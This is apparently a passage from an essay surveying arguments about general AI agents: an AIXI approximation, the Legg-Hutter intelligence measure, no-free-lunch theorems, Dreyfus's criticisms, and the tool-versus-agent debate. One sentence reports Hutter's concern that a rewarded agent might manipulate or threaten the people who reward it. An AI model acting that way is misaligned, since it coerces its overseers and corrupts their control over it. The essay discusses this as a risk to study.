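| Tiger behind one of two doors | 11 | 96 | about 9 | 5 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 25 | 64 | about 3 | 9 |
| Poker with three cards | 8 | 42 | about 5 | 2 |
| Pacman with a limited view | 26 | 96 | about 4 | 4 |

In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other hides gold (+10). Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. If the agent listens once and opens the door that seems safe, the average reward for opening it is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the same thing both times, the door is safe with probability 0.97, and the average rises to about +6.7. A good agent therefore has to accept the penalty for gathering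 information before it opens a door, and this program has to learn from experience that listening is worth the penalty.

The program did as well as or better than two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where Veness and colleagues compared them. This is decent evidence that one learning method can handle several unfamiliar tasks. However, they adjusted the program's settings for each problem. They also made it take random actions while learning, because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to account for the value of exploring.

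"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" describes a version of AIXI that is practical to run because it gives up most of AIXI's generality. In a Pacman maze of 17 × 17 cells, the program predicts what will happen from only its last few moves. It can learn that running into walls is bad, but it can't use anything it saw ten moves ago to work out where it is.

### Measuring generality

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the idea behind AIXI into a score for any agent in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score is

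Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent's policy, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest code for the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Full reward adds 1/8 to the agent's score when K(μ) is 3, but only 1/32 when K(μ) is 5.

The score treats generality as a matter of degree and doesn't depend on how an agent works. The reflex program, which does well in one sort of corridor, would gain little from most environments. But the weights fall so fast with complexity that the tasks people care about hardly affect the score. If a city's streets and traffic could be described in 1,000 bits, which is surely too few, perfect driving there would add about 10⁻³⁰¹. A program slightly better at predicting simple repeating patterns could easily score higher than an automated taxi. Like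 AIXI, the score also depends on the choice of U, and nobody can compute it exactly.

### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

Although AIXI's formula is short, a powerful agent that can actually run cannot be a short program, as Legg (2006) showed in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He considered programs that predict the next bit of a sequence, and said that a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

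For any such program p, there is a sequence that p can never learn. Each bit of this sequence is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. Code for the sequence needs only p and a short instruction to reverse its predictions, so it is only slightly longer than p. If p can learn every sequence whose shortest code has n bits or fewer, this sequence must need more than n bits, so p itself must have at least about n bits.

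Legg also proved that predictors of nearly this length exist for every n, so the result rules out powerful programs only if they are small. He also showed that, beyond a certain complexity, mathematicians using a fixed set of axioms can't prove that a particular program is this powerful, even if it is.

This fits the systems people have built, in which the loop around a language model is short but the model is enormous. A short training program can produce a complex predictor because the data supply most of the complexity. The third step of the argument still holds, but generality also requires all that data.

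### What no free lunch excludes

Some people think the no-free-lunch theorems make a general agent impossible. The best known of these theorems are in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), which shows that all search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Predicting a sequence works the same way. Suppose one program guesses that a three-bit sequence starts with 0 and that each later bit will repeat the one before. It gets all three bits of 000 right and none of 101. Another program also guesses 0 first, but then guesses that each bit will differ from the one before. It gets all three bits of 010 right and none of 111. Averaged over all eight three-bit sequences, both programs get 1.5 bits right, as would any other program.

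The no-free-lunch theorems show that no program beats the others on average when every possible problem counts equally. But almost all of those problems contain no pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 of all sequences of 1,000 bits have a code more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence itself, because there are too few short codes. In a world with regularities, an agent loses little by doing worse than chance on patternless sequences, since it rarely meets them. The theorems don't apply to AIXI or the Legg-Hutter score, which give simple environments more weight. The theorems also don't address whether our world is regular enough for one general method to do well.

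### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Dreyfus attacked the third step. When two researchers defined progress in artificial intelligence as movement towards the ultimate goal, he replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He later called this kind of mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

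Dreyfus distinguished a continuum, where each advance takes more effort than the last, from a discontinuity, where more effort with the same methods produces no further progress. Early success is compatible with both, so it can't show which one researchers face.

His evidence was a pattern of quick success followed by stagnation. In machine translation, researchers soon built automatic dictionaries and thought a working system was close. Bar-Hillel observed that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few left were very hard. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over ten years, and the results were still poor. The General Problem Solver ended similarly. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes its developers' admission that it quickly ran out of memory and could solve only modest problems. They also acknowledged that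 conceptual difficulties would remain even on larger computers.

He also explained that a chess program succeeds when it can examine enough of the possible moves, while a person first notices that some part of the board looks promising and examines moves only there. One program considered 26,000 alternatives in 15 minutes to find a good move, while a human player considers 100 or 200. If this sense of what is relevant isn't a faster kind of search, a program that only searches will never acquire it.

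Chess turned out to be a poor example for him. In 1997, 30 years later than Simon had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching an enormous number of positions. Even if people play chess differently, a machine didn't have to copy them to win.

But Deep Blue could only play chess. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, notes that children with no expertise would have beaten it at a new variant of the game, and that AlphaGo couldn't read the rules of Go in plain English and write a program to play it. The entry concludes that researchers had not produced anything to indicate that general intelligence would eventually follow. That judgement is now out of date, at least on the point about AlphaGo, since language-model agents have built more than 100 browser games from written specifications. They used methods very different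 from the search in AlphaGo or Deep Blue, much as Dreyfus would have expected.

Russell and Norvig answer that Dreyfus's criticism applies to programming computers with explicit facts and logical rules, not to computers in general. They also complain that he doesn't explain how the right move gets into a grandmaster's head. If some process in the brain puts it there, a program might be able to carry out a similar process.

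In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert mocked an argument that a computer couldn't move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played table tennis against people, so this was a risky limit to claim, though other claimed limits on computers may still be real.

Dreyfus changed his position. In 1965, he thought that significant advances in the harder areas would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only known example. By 1992, he had welcomed neural networks as a more plausible approach, although they ran on ordinary digital computers. He also acknowledged that the failure of the older research didn't prove its goal was impossible.

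The first-step fallacy is therefore a strong objection to Simon's forecast but a weaker one to the four steps. Climbing a tree is not a way to reach the moon, but the rockets that took people there obeyed the same laws of motion as the climber. Similarly, the corridor programs show that nothing about code prevents it from bringing about a chosen result. They provide almost no information about which methods will work for harder goals or how many resources those methods will need.

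### Choosing an action without executing it

In the first step, programs both choose and execute actions, but choosing can be separated from executing. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, emphasized this distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). In his terms, an agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then performs it. A tool makes the same calculation but displays the result, and a person decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it displays a route and the driver decides whether to follow it.

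Karnofsky proposed that very capable software might take this form and so avoid many of the dangers of agents. One such danger, which Hutter describes, is that a sufficiently intelligent agent that people reward for its work might get more reward by manipulating or threatening them.

If the distinction holds, a program could be extremely good at working out how to achieve goals without being an advanced agent. But the difference can be small, as the corridor robot shows. The planning program is a tool if it displays "step right" and a person pushes the robot, but one more line of code that sends the command to the motors makes it an agent. Similarly, a language model that only produces text becomes an agent when a short loop carries out the commands in the text. So anyone who can build a powerful planning tool can probably also build an agent, unless something prevents them from connecting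 the tool to a system that carries out its plans.

Replying to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a person can see whether a route on a map is sensible, but can't as easily check a complicated plan for a goal such as curing a disease. The person would have to trust the tool, and making its advice trustworthy would raise many of the same problems as making an agent safe.

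Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will also tend to outperform tools, because they don't have to wait for a person at each step and can choose actions that help them learn. In the tiger problem, for example, opening either door without listening gives an average result of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the first useful action is to get more information. A tool can recommend listening, but a person then has to listen, report the result and ask again, which is easy with two doors but would be very slow for a task that took a thousand such steps.

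These replies show that tools are easy to turn into agents and that people will often have reasons to do so, but they don't rule out keeping a tool as a tool. When mistakes would be serious and there is time to check each step, a person may well prefer the slower tool.

### The disagreement in 2026

Researchers disagree about whether agents built on language models are on a continuum or approaching a discontinuity. The case for a continuum rests largely on METR's time horizons, which grew about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Much the same kind of model and loop produced this growth, which would be surprising if the method could not extend to general work.

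The case against is that those tasks leave out work where success is a matter of judgement, and METR's own update found that models did less well on such work. Bar-Hillel's remark about translation could apply here, since the problems solved so far may be the ones that are easiest to specify and check.

Some researchers want to train explicit world models, which Zhu's 2026 introduction treats as a basis for generalist agents, while others expect enough general training to produce whatever model an agent needs. The theorem from Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently general agent will contain a world model however people train it, so it supports neither approach over the other.

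Progress on checkable tasks alone won't settle whether there is a discontinuity. If there is one, results on tasks that require judgement should level off while the time horizon on checkable tasks continues to grow. Otherwise, agents should also improve at tasks that require judgement as people train larger models on more data, though perhaps more slowly.
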